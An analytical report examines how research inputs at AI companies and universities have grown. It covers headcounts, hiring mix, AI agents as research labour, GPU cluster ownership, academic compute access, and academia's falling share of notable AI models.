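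Other figures from 2023 show rapid hiring. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had grown from 375 people in February of that year to 770, and Anthropic from 85 to 300. Ho and Whitfill's measure of OpenAI's research effort covers 2022 to 2025, so a rate of around 2.4x fits that period better than the long-run 1.7x.

Public staff counts are too sparse to show whether hiring sped up or slowed down in 2026. Epoch AI's database has only 51 counts, spread over several companies and about ten years, and Epoch AI warns that a newly reported count may be months old. News outlets report revenue more often than headcount, so when Epoch AI calculates revenue per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic, it assumes that staff numbers have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. A growth rate calculated from these staff estimates would partly reflect that assumption.

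Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's total includes its lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, whereas Google DeepMind relies partly on people who work elsewhere in Google and aren't in its count. Google merged its Google Brain team into DeepMind in 2023, which could raise DeepMind's headcount without any hiring. Companies also differ in how much work they outsource.

### How many of the staff do research

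Job advertisements give some idea of which parts of a company are growing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the roles that leading AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. The figures in parentheses are from a year earlier.

| Share of open roles | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 7% | 12% |
| Sales and related work | 28% (18%) | 31% (17%) |
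| Helping customers adopt AI | 17% (11%) | 11% (5%) |

The last row covers technical jobs such as "forward deployed engineer", in which an employee helps a client build AI into its business. Denain and Hutcheson treat these jobs as part of sales.

OpenAI was advertising around 50 research jobs and nearly 200 in sales and related work, out of about 700 in all. The total follows from its 21 openings for work on its own chips, which made up 3% of its listed roles.

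These are shares of advertised jobs, not of current staff or future hires. One advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or to none, and companies may approach well-known researchers directly. A narrow count of research jobs also leaves out some of the people that research depends on, such as the engineers who build the systems for training models. OpenAI's published figures on its "researchers" include infrastructure engineers and managers in its research organisation. Research labour by this definition would be larger than the 7% suggests, though still well short of total headcount.

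If the mix of staff changes, a company's research workforce can grow at a very different rate from its headcount. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 1,600 (40%) do research. It doubles its staff in a year, but only a quarter of the 4,000 new employees are researchers. It then has 2,600 researchers, or 32.5% of its staff. Its research workforce has grown 1.6-fold, a log growth rate of 0.49, compared with 0.69 for headcount. If only a tenth of the new employees were researchers, the research workforce would have grown 1.25-fold.

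If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same year and labour were the only input, total headcount would give returns to research (r) of 1.6. Research staff would give 2.3 in the first case and 4.9 in the second. Counting salespeople as researchers therefore underestimates r whenever the sales force grows faster than the research staff, even if academia contributes nothing.

Headcount also weights every researcher equally, though companies pay some far more than others. Among AI researchers in US industry, the top 1% earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million by 2019, in 2015 dollars. Top academic salaries rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. If pay reflects how much a person contributes, headcount understates the labour a company gains by hiring a few leading researchers.

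One could measure labour by the total wage bill instead of headcount, but when companies compete for the same few people, pay rises without anyone doing more research. AI companies can afford to bid high because staff are a fairly small part of their costs. Epoch AI found in February 2026 that staff accounted for less than a quarter of spending at three AI companies, while compute made up 54% to 62%. The wage bill would therefore probably overstate the growth of research labour in years when competition for talent intensified. Headcount could err in either direction, depending on whether new researchers are better or worse than existing ones.

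### Researchers in universities

Part of the growth in AI companies' research workforce comes from researchers leaving universities, which doesn't change the total number of researchers. In 2013, for example, Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a start-up that came out of his laboratory at the University of Toronto, and joined the company with two graduate students.

The best data on these moves come from economists who linked US Census Bureau employment records to academic publications and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Moves from universities to companies accelerated after 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer design. Young researchers accounted for much of the increase, and many of them joined large, long-established firms.

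These shares imply that the industry workforce grew roughly 5% a year faster than the academic one between 2001 and 2019. This assumes that everyone outside industry worked at a university, which gives 0.9 industry researchers for each academic in 2001 and 2.1 in 2019. The difference is small compared with OpenAI's yearly doubling because "industry" here includes many firms that grew far more slowly. The data also miss anyone without an academic publication record, which probably leaves out many of the engineers at AI companies.

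Researchers who left academia for good kept doing research, but they wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average, while their patents increased more than sixfold. One of Ho and Whitfill's two measures of research effort is the number of papers on language processing. As more researchers join companies, this number can grow more slowly than the work behind it. Estimates of r based on papers would then be too high, whereas Ho and Whitfill expect omitting academia to make them too low.

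The census figures end in 2019, before the period that matters most for estimates about language models. No good yearly series covers the academic AI workforce since then. Building one would be hard because it would require deciding whether doctoral students count as researchers and whether a biologist who uses machine learning works on AI. Some people would also belong in both the academic and company totals, and after 2017 a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs.

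Other statistics are only loosely related to the number of academics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI publications was still growing, but publications can also grow because each researcher writes more papers. It also found that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers were moving to the United States than in 2017. The number fell 80% in the last year alone, so a year earlier it was still more than half its 2017 level. The migration figures combine academics with company staff and count arrivals in a single country. The US workforce could keep growing for years with few arrivals if enough people trained there and stayed.

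Academic labour has nevertheless almost certainly grown more slowly than staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. A doctorate takes several years, and universities create new posts slowly. A department that doubled in size every year would be extraordinary, and nothing suggests that the whole field did so. Ho and Whitfill are therefore very likely right that labour grew more slowly at OpenAI and in academia combined than at OpenAI alone, but nobody has the data needed to calculate how much more slowly.

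### AI agents as research labour

Until recently, a company that wanted more research labour had to hire people. It can now also run more AI agents, which write code, start experiments and look for errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives the most detailed public account of how much a company uses these agents. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time.

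The figure of 3.1 measures how long the agents ran, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't make them equivalent to three extra researchers. A single agent running around the clock would provide three eight-hour agent-workdays for each day its user worked, and Tunguz, a venture capitalist, suggested that this might largely explain OpenAI's figure. In practice, many researchers run several agents at once for part of the day.

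How much labour the agents add depends on how much they get done in an hour compared with a human researcher. The table shows several scenarios for a company that doubles its research staff in a year and goes from almost no agents to OpenAI's level of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday.

| Value of an agent-hour, in human hours | Labour per researcher | Yearly growth in total labour | Log growth rate |
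|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0x | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.6x | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.1x | 1.63 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 8.2x | 2.10 |

Nobody has measured the number in the first column. It probably differs a lot from task to task, and the average may fall as researchers start running agents on less important work. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds many hours to the total, but may save a person only a few minutes of checking in the morning.

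OpenAI's data on how often agents succeed are more informative than its data on how long they run. Success rates, as judged by an AI classifier on tasks with a clear outcome, generally rose between January and July. But a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures from November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs, but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

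It's hard to estimate from results like these how much agents speed up research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the available evidence in July and found little that could serve as a quantitative measure. For example, Anthropic had asked 18 people about its model Claude Mythos Preview, and four thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software and instructions around it. Their answers are useful but can't be converted into a growth rate. METR also noted that reports of AI systems improving on hard technical problems are biased towards successes, and that it is difficult to compare the AI's contribution with the human effort involved.

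Research also has steps that agents don't yet do, and these limit how much agents can speed it up. If agents instantly do the tasks that used to fill half of a researcher's day, the researcher can get through at most twice as much work, no matter how many agents are running. If those tasks filled 80% of the day, the limit is five times as much. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote in August. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

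Compute is another bottleneck. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, as researchers increasingly used agents. But the company's compute had also grown a lot, which may have contributed as much to the increase as the agents did. Agents probably saved researchers time fixing technical problems. Requests for help fell in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding sessions where colleagues could ask for help with their experiments.

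Agents also make job titles a less reliable guide to who does technical work. OpenAI found that employees in non-technical jobs regularly use Codex, its coding agent, for programming and data analysis. Some of them may now contribute to research without appearing in any count of researchers.

### Spending on agents

Spending on agents has grown far faster than staff. Edelman and Emberson (2026), in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimated how fast OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Their method lets the growth rate change partway through the data, so monthly doubling describes only the recent period. That rate can't continue for long, since it would multiply use by 4,096 in a year.

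Median use of agents gives a similar result. According to Tunguz, the median researcher at OpenAI used $14 worth of agents a day in late March. OpenAI reported a figure of more than $600 for mid-August. That is about 43-fold growth, or a doubling every 26 days. The median can rise faster than the total, though, when a new tool spreads from a few enthusiasts to everyone else, and the median researcher was using agents only modestly at the start of the year. By August, the heaviest tenth of users were each spending more than $7,000 a day, and Udinmwen reported that some top researchers had reached $23,000 a day by November.

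These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, which normally include a margin over the cost of computing, so they probably overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models. Recorded spending also doubles if researchers switch to a model that costs twice as much per word, even if they give it the same tasks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guessed that a jump in late July came from researchers getting access to a new model. If so, some of the increase may reflect a higher price, although a better model may also do more useful work per dollar.

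Spending also includes failed attempts. An agent that tries a task five times and fails uses more computation than one that succeeds at once, but it adds less labour. Researchers who don't pay for agents themselves also have little reason to stop when the next task is worth less than it costs. Rapid growth in spending is good evidence that researchers find agents useful, but it doesn't show that research labour at OpenAI is doubling every month, or anything close to it.

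A measure of research effort that adds agents' work to labour can also count the same input twice, because agents run on chips that are already part of a company's research compute, such as the 12% that Anthropic reported for research by AI systems. The measure should subtract those chips from compute.

For the years up to 2025, the number of research staff, where available, is probably a reasonable measure of research labour. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for less time than people worked, and the median researcher used them little at the start of that year. After that, headcount leaves out a growing part of the labour. The formula for r also becomes unreliable, because it assumes steady growth, and labour that includes agents has not grown steadily in 2026.

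## Who owns the GPU clusters?

Ho and Whitfill observed that private companies owned an increasing share of GPU clusters. The evidence comes from Pilz and colleagues, who reported in April 2025 that companies' share of the computing power in their dataset had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%, while the share of governments and universities had fallen below 20%. This change is too large to be a quirk of the data. But the public share combines universities with government laboratories, and ownership is a poor guide to how much compute academics can use.

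### Finding and classifying the clusters

There is no official register of AI clusters. Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and ran further searches for each country. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible clusters from the more than 20,000 websites these searches returned, and the team checked them by hand. The team also added systems from other sources, such as Epoch AI's dataset of notable models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that relies on owners to submit their results. Two analysts searched Chinese-language sources.

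The sector shares are based on 470 clusters, excluding planned systems, probable duplicates and clusters the team wasn't confident existed. The team weighted each cluster by its 16-bit performance, so one cluster with 100,000 chips counts as much as a hundred clusters with 1,000 chips each of the same kind.

A cluster must have at least 1% of the leading system's performance to be included in the dataset, so the threshold rises whenever someone builds a new largest machine. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. This rule excludes small clusters in every sector, but it probably affects universities most. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers high-performance computing, reports that Texas A&M University is spending $45 million on a cluster of 760 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. That cluster should be among the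 most powerful AI machines at any North American university, but it would be too small to meet the March 2025 threshold.

Pilz and colleagues call a cluster private if a company owns it and public if a government body or university owns it. They call it mixed if it has owners from both sectors, or if it is a private project that got more than 25% of its funding from a government.

### The shift to private ownership

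The private share rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% by March 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Mixed clusters made up the rest in March 2025.

The largest AI clusters also used to belong to governments and now belong to companies. Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the largest in 2019. China's Sunway OceanLight overtook it, followed by Oak Ridge's Frontier, which still led in June 2023. A year later the largest known cluster was Meta's, and in March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with about $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems. Companies also build many more clusters than governments do, because they have millions of users to serve.

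Epoch AI calculated how fast each sector's total capacity grew over this period, while the study compares only the growth of each sector's leading machines.

| Yearly growth, 2019 to early 2025 | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total installed capacity | 2.7x | 1.8x |
| Leading systems (90% range) | 2.7x (2.5–2.9x) | 1.9x (1.6–2.2x) |

The numbers are similar and easy to confuse, but they could have been quite different. A company that has one cluster and opens nine identical ones increases its total capacity tenfold without building a larger machine. For the leading systems, Pilz and colleagues also found that if the two sectors had the same underlying growth rate, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time.

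Only the growth of total capacity can explain the change in shares. The ratio of private to public capacity grew 1.5x a year, or 11.4x over six years, which would turn a 40:60 split into about 88:12. The reported split is 84:16 if we ignore the mixed clusters. This is consistent with the growth rates, since rounding could explain much of the difference. For example, growth of 2.65x and 1.84x would round to the published rates but give 86:14. The trend lines also don't have to pass exactly through the first and last years' data.

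The public sector's capacity grew 1.8x a year, doubling about every 14 months, even as its share fell. Over six years, it grew roughly 34-fold, while the companies' capacity grew almost 390-fold.

### What the dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI cluster capacity. Epoch AI's short summary of the sector trend omits this and describes the 80% as the private share of "global AI computing capacity". That description would be true only if the dataset were a representative sample.

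Coverage varies a lot between companies and types of chip. The dataset includes about 43% of the H100s Meta was thought to have at the end of 2024, but only 5% of those Google bought that year and none of Amazon's or Apple's. It includes between 20% and 37% of all H100s and H200s Nvidia had made, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia's customers and cloud companies with capacity to rent have some reason to advertise a new cluster. Google used its TPUs in its own data centres and had little to gain from announcing how many it had.

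Public clusters are easier to find than company ones because governments usually publish the cost, location and chip count of a new supercomputer, and many submit it to the Top500. Pilz and colleagues believe their dataset covers government systems much better than industry systems, in which case the true public share was below 15%. At the extreme, if they found every public cluster and all the missing capacity belonged to companies, the public share of the world total would have been 15% of the 10–20% that the dataset covers, or 1.5–3%. The true share is probably between 1.5% and 15%, although counting the many campus clusters below the size threshold would raise it slightly.

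Uneven coverage distorts the growth rates only if it changed over time. If the team found half of all public capacity and a tenth of all private capacity in every year, the growth rates would still be right, although the shares would be wrong. If companies became more secretive or moved to chips that the searches tend to miss, private capacity grew faster than 2.7x a year. It's hard to think of a plausible error in the other direction large enough to reverse the trend.

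Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022, probably to avoid attention from US regulators. Epoch AI keeps its full records on Chinese clusters private to protect its sources. The published dataset omits these clusters' names and source links, and rounds their specifications to one significant figure. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a given Chinese cluster belongs to a company or the state, which can be hard to distinguish in China anyway. But China had only about 15% of the capacity in the dataset in March 2025, so mistakes about its clusters couldn't have produced the whole shift.

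### Counting chips instead of clusters

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* instead starts with the number of chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and works out who bought them, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports. This method doesn't depend on owners announcing their clusters, so it includes the TPUs that Pilz and colleagues mostly missed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, and almost 4 million of that was TPUs.

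Epoch AI found that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These companies are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Their combined capacity grew about 1.2 times as fast per year as everyone else's.

The 71% covers only five companies, so it doesn't update the 80% figure for the whole private sector, which also includes xAI, smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, and Chinese technology firms. Chinese customers had just over 5% of the world's compute, not counting smuggled chips. That leaves about 24% for all other owners, including every government and university outside China. Most of the public share must fall within this 24%, which also includes a good deal of private compute. These figures are consistent with a public share of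 15% or less, but don't narrow it further.

Epoch AI has not published newer figures for the private and public shares. It has stopped maintaining the clusters dataset, and its *GPU Clusters* page now directs readers to a database of large AI data centres. That database can't be used to update the shares, because it concentrates on the biggest sites. At launch it covered 13 US data centres with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, around 15% of the chips delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

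Newer data suggest that the gap between the largest private and public machines has widened. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024. That is about 3.3x a year, faster than the 2.7x that Pilz and colleagues found for leading private systems. Public machines would have had to grow as fast to avoid falling further behind.

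Some of the largest planned government-backed projects won't count as public. The European Union plans to build five "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 H100e. According to a policy brief from the think tank interface, a €20 billion fund will cover about a third of each site's capital cost. That is more than 25%, so Pilz and colleagues would classify the sites as mixed. Epoch AI also classifies a very large campus in Abu Dhabi and a one-gigawatt site in France as mixed in its list of planned clusters. Governments could therefore pay for a lot of new compute over the next few years while the public share keeps falling.

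### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and both ownership datasets count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. The clusters dataset lists Oracle as the owner of the cluster at the data centre in Abilene, Texas, which is part of OpenAI's Stargate project. The dataset's notes describe a plan for Oracle to lease the cluster to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI.

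Arrangements like this don't affect the private share, since all the parties are companies. Ownership is misleading when the owner and the user belong to different sectors. The French company Mistral probably trained its Mistral Large model on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. Oak Ridge lets researchers from industry use Frontier. Conversely, academics can rent chips from cloud companies or get them for free, and this compute counts as private.

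Academics don't rent much computing power. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. One reason is that renting costs more than buying. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, whereas reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. A university that owns the server also has to pay for electricity and staff, which narrows the gap, but many universities cover those costs centrally, so an individual research group may not have to pay them itself.

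Renting is even less realistic for large experiments. Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics. At $2 an hour each, 5,000 H100s would cost about $1.7 million a week.

### Universities and national laboratories

Much of the public compute in the clusters dataset belongs to government laboratories rather than universities. The dataset totals about 1.1 million H100e, of which around 160,000 are public. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,000 H100e, or 22% of the performance of Colossus, and Frontier has another 15,000. Together, these two machines account for more than a third of the public compute.

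National laboratories also use their supercomputers for a lot of work unrelated to AI research, such as simulating the climate, nuclear fusion and new materials. The GPUs in these machines count in full as AI compute because they could train language models, but most academics who study language models will never run a job on them.

Shu and colleagues are unusual in separating university clusters from those of national laboratories. They estimate that from 2020 to 2025, capacity grew about 18% a year at US universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At 18% a year, university capacity would have grown only 2.3-fold in five years.

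These growth rates are poorly supported. To support the 43%, the survey states that the leading laboratory systems doubled in performance roughly every 18 months, which would be 59% a year, and that the top machine's performance rose from 0.20 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) in 2020 to 1.74 in 2024, which would be 72%. The industry examples use 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, while supercomputer rankings use 64-bit speeds. The 78% growth rate is also far below the 2.7-fold growth, or 170%, that Pilz and colleagues found for companies. The survey doesn't list the university data behind the 18%. It is reasonable evidence that universities' computing power grew more slowly than national laboratories', but not of how much more slowly.

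The boundary between university and national systems is also blurry. Frontera, a supercomputer at the University of Texas at Austin, is on a university campus but serves researchers across the country. Shu and colleagues include it among the leading university systems, yet their definition of the national sector covers centres that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds for nationwide use. Reclassifying one such machine could considerably change the measured growth rate of university compute.

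### What academics can use

Most academic AI research uses very few chips. The typical researcher in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could get eight to sixteen. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip. About two thirds rated their institution's cluster 3 or less out of 5, and one reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs. The survey may not be representative, because it had only 50 respondents, recruited through social media and personal contacts.

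*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering 5,889 papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as language models.) The median paper that reported its hardware also used four GPUs. But only about one paper in six gave a number, and 46% of surveyed authors whose papers did give one said they had used more, often because the number left out experiments that didn't make it into the paper.

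The median is a poor guide to how much compute academia has in total, because a few groups have most of it. The mean in Hao and colleagues' data was 46 GPUs, more than ten times the median. An earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found that 88% of respondents had access to less than 10% of all the GPUs reported. (NLP, natural language processing, is the field that studies language models.) The respondents included company researchers, and staff at large companies had more GPUs than academics. An estimate of total academic compute would have to account for the best-equipped groups, which a small survey can easily miss.

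The table compares some of the resources available to academics. The figures for Florida, Texas A&M and Amazon are based on Shu and colleagues' survey, and the Swiss figure comes from Khandelwal and colleagues.

| Resource | Who can use it | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| HiPerGator AI (1,120 A100s) | University of Florida | 350 H100e |
| Planned Hopper cluster | Texas A&M University | 760 H100e |
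| Swiss AI initiative (planned in 2024) | All Swiss universities | 10,000 H100e |
| Amazon's Trainium research cluster | University laboratories and other researchers | up to 27,000 H100e |
| OpenAI's compute stock, end of 2025 | OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e |

Amazon announced its cluster of 40,000 Trainium chips in late 2024. The capacity in the table is calculated as if they are all Trainium2s, and it would be much lower if many are first-generation chips. Even so, Amazon's research programme may offer academics more compute than any American university owns. Google also gives researchers free time on a shared pool of more than 1,000 TPUs if they publish their findings. All of this compute counts as private in an ownership dataset.

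Universities' own clusters look similar outside the United States. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, or about one for every three. Most of the GPUs were A100s or older, and the users came from every field that needs computing, not just AI.

University clusters can also be hard to keep running. When funding for Bede, a GPU system shared by eight universities in northern England, ended in July 2026, six of them agreed to pay for another year. According to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026), each of the six now gets a sixth of the same machine instead of an eighth, while researchers elsewhere have lost their allocation.

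In the United States, the main programme for sharing AI compute is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. NSF reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, with help from over 25 private partners. NSF announced that one partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, had promised a million hours of H100 time, equivalent to 114 H100s running for a year. OpenAI's compute stock at the end of 2025 could supply the same amount in about 35 minutes.

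NAIRR is becoming permanent. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, as Bruch (2026) reported for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will lead the work. The award, $7 million a year, pays for coordinating and supporting the service. Participating providers supply the computing, so the size of the award doesn't show how much compute researchers will get.

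The future of NSF's older programme, ACCESS, is less certain. It gives researchers time on supercomputers around the country, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the programme's current funding ends in 2027. Even on these shared national systems, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023.

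### How fast academic compute is growing

Ho and Whitfill lacked a history of academic compute in 2025, and nobody seems to have published one since. Data are thin even within a single field. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) describes the distribution of GPUs across NLP research as still underexplored. A proper time series would have to combine campus clusters, national programmes, cloud rentals and donated computing time, and separate AI research from other uses.

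University budgets give a rough estimate of how fast universities' purchases of computing power have grown. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at American computing departments with doctoral programmes rose about 50% between 2020 and 2025, or about 8% a year before adjusting for inflation. If departments spent a constant share of this on chips, and performance per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year, the computing power they bought each year would have grown about 1.4-fold a year. The true rate may well be higher, because departments have probably shifted money towards GPUs and because spending at the richest ones has recently risen much faster than the median. At the 90th percentile, spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year.

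Estimates of academic compute growth therefore range from about 1.2x a year, based on Shu and colleagues' university figure, to 1.8x, if universities kept pace with the whole public sector. None directly measures academic AI research, but all are well below the roughly 4x yearly growth in OpenAI's total compute from 2023 to 2025, and below most estimates of growth in its research compute.

Compute for academic research on language models may have grown faster than academic compute as a whole. Hao and colleagues found that the typical number of GPUs per project stayed about the same from 2022 to 2024, while papers on foundation models rose from 2% to 35% of all papers accepted at the eight conferences. Many of these researchers had presumably been using the same GPUs for other kinds of machine learning. A laboratory that switches from image recognition to language models adds to the compute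 used for language models without buying any GPUs. This counts as growth in inputs to language model research, but not in inputs to AI research as a whole.

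## Why do so few notable AI models now come from universities?

Epoch AI has identified 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and the other seven came from collaborations between the two or from other kinds of organisation. Ho and Whitfill cited academia's falling share of these models as one of four reasons to think research inputs had grown more slowly in academia than at OpenAI. Universities train few large models, mainly because of the cost. But their share is also low because Epoch AI's criteria favour companies and most university research doesn't produce a new model.

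### How Epoch AI selects and sorts the models

Epoch AI's database has 3,731 models, of which Epoch AI marks 1,128 as notable. Purely theoretical work doesn't qualify, because someone must actually have trained the model. According to Epoch AI, a model is notable if it meets at least one of these criteria:

- It was the best existing model for a task of genuine interest, usually judged by a recognised benchmark (a standard test).
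- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- It has more than a million monthly users.
- It cost more than $1 million to train, in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- It has similar historical significance.
- Epoch AI's staff consider it equally notable for another reason, such as unusually good performance for its cost.

When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI usually includes only the one that took the most compute to train.

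Epoch AI then assigns each model to a sector based on the organisations behind it. A model counts as a collaboration if at least 30% of its authors work at companies and at least 30% at universities. A model with seven authors from companies and three from universities is therefore a collaboration, while one with eight from companies and two from universities presumably counts as an industry model.

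Universities take part in more notable models than the academic category suggests. Stanford HAI lists Tsinghua University as a developer of four notable models in 2025 and the University of Illinois as a developer of three, but only one model that year counted as academic. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that companies and universities write many more papers together than they did around 2010, so this difference probably matters more than it used to.

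### From an academic lead to one model in 95

Universities released more notable models than companies until 2014, and companies have led since, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, which uses Epoch AI's data. Industry's share rose from 60% in 2023 to about 90% in 2024. The table shows the counts for the last two full years, as Stanford HAI first published them.

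| Year of release | Industry | Academia | Collaboration of the two | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (counted in March 2025) | 55 (90.2%) | 0 | 5 (8.2%) | 1 (1.6%) | 61 |
| 2025 (counted in February 2026) | 87 (91.6%) | 1 (1.1%) | 5 (5.3%) | 2 (2.1%) | 95 |

The table's apparent large increase in notable models from companies between 2024 and 2025 is mostly due to when Epoch AI counted them. By February 2026 it had raised its total for 2024 from 61 to 98, so the number of notable models fell slightly in 2025.

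Epoch AI also revises its counts for older years. Its total for 2018 dropped from 51 to 37 between the two editions. A stricter citation rule may be part of the reason, because older descriptions of the database give a threshold of only 1,000 citations, as the dataset's main page still does. Raising the threshold to 5,000 would remove models that qualified only through a paper with 1,000 to 5,000 citations, and many of those models probably came from universities.

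The 2025 numbers aren't final either. The full chapter of the 2026 report lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, while the web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), lists 59 and 35.

Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* uses data from 26 November 2026 and marks that year as incomplete. Epoch AI usually adds major models within two weeks of their release, but less prominent ones can take months. The 2026 count therefore probably includes most of the big companies' releases and fewer of the universities', so it is not reliable evidence of a new low for academia.

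### Cost, engineers, data and departures

If the cost of training holds universities back, they should develop an especially small share of the models that need a lot of compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined this using a dataset of about 650 notable models, focusing on the quarter that used the most compute relative to others of their time. Universities made around 65% of these in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams of only company researchers made 81%.

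The gap is wider for the largest models. In 2022, 23 models came out with over a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Companies made 16 of them on their own, and universities made one.

Universities could compete at the top in the early 2010s because even the largest training runs were fairly cheap. Today, a model must cost at least $1 million to train to qualify as notable on cost alone. At $2 an hour, that pays for 500,000 hours on an H100. An academic project typically has four GPUs, and even if they were all H100s, they would take about 14 years to provide that many hours.

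It is hard to tell whether universities are held back by a shortage of engineers or a shortage of money. A large training run has to be split across many chips, and someone has to step in when hardware fails. Universities rarely have staff for this, since doctoral students mostly work alone or in small teams. Besiroglu and colleagues found that leading industry papers on language processing often deal with problems such as parallel training and memory use, which leading academic papers rarely discuss. But this difference could be a result of the compute gap as much as a cause of it, since a group with four GPUs has little reason to study how to train on thousands.

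The largest academic model that Besiroglu and colleagues found among those trained on unlabelled data, as language models are, was ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model of proteins. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which shows that academics could run a fairly large training job when they had the machines. Even so, training it took less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

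In China, government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence give researchers exceptional funding and compute, and Chinese research organisations made a notable fraction of the large models that didn't come from companies. This suggests that money is the main constraint, though it doesn't show whether chips or engineers matter more, because laboratories can spend money on both.

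There is less evidence about data. Companies have proprietary datasets that universities can't use, but an organisation outside industry can get strong results by choosing its data carefully. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It has almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and gets comparable results on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to removing duplicates and selecting better data. It does clearly worse on at least one test, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, where Stanford HAI's web summary shows OLMo 3 in last place with 78.1% and the other models in the chart above 91%.

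Researchers leaving for companies can explain only a small part of the decline. In the census data on AI researchers, the number of industry researchers per academic rose about 2.3-fold between 2001 and 2019. If each sector's output of models had grown in proportion to its researchers, the ratio of non-academic to academic models would have risen by a similar factor. For the most compute-intensive models, it rose about 17-fold in roughly a decade, from 35:65 to 90:10. The timing doesn't fit well either, because companies overtook universities in notable models around 2014, while moves to industry sped up after 2017. Departures would explain more of the decline if the people who left were the ones most able to train large models, and some of them surely were.

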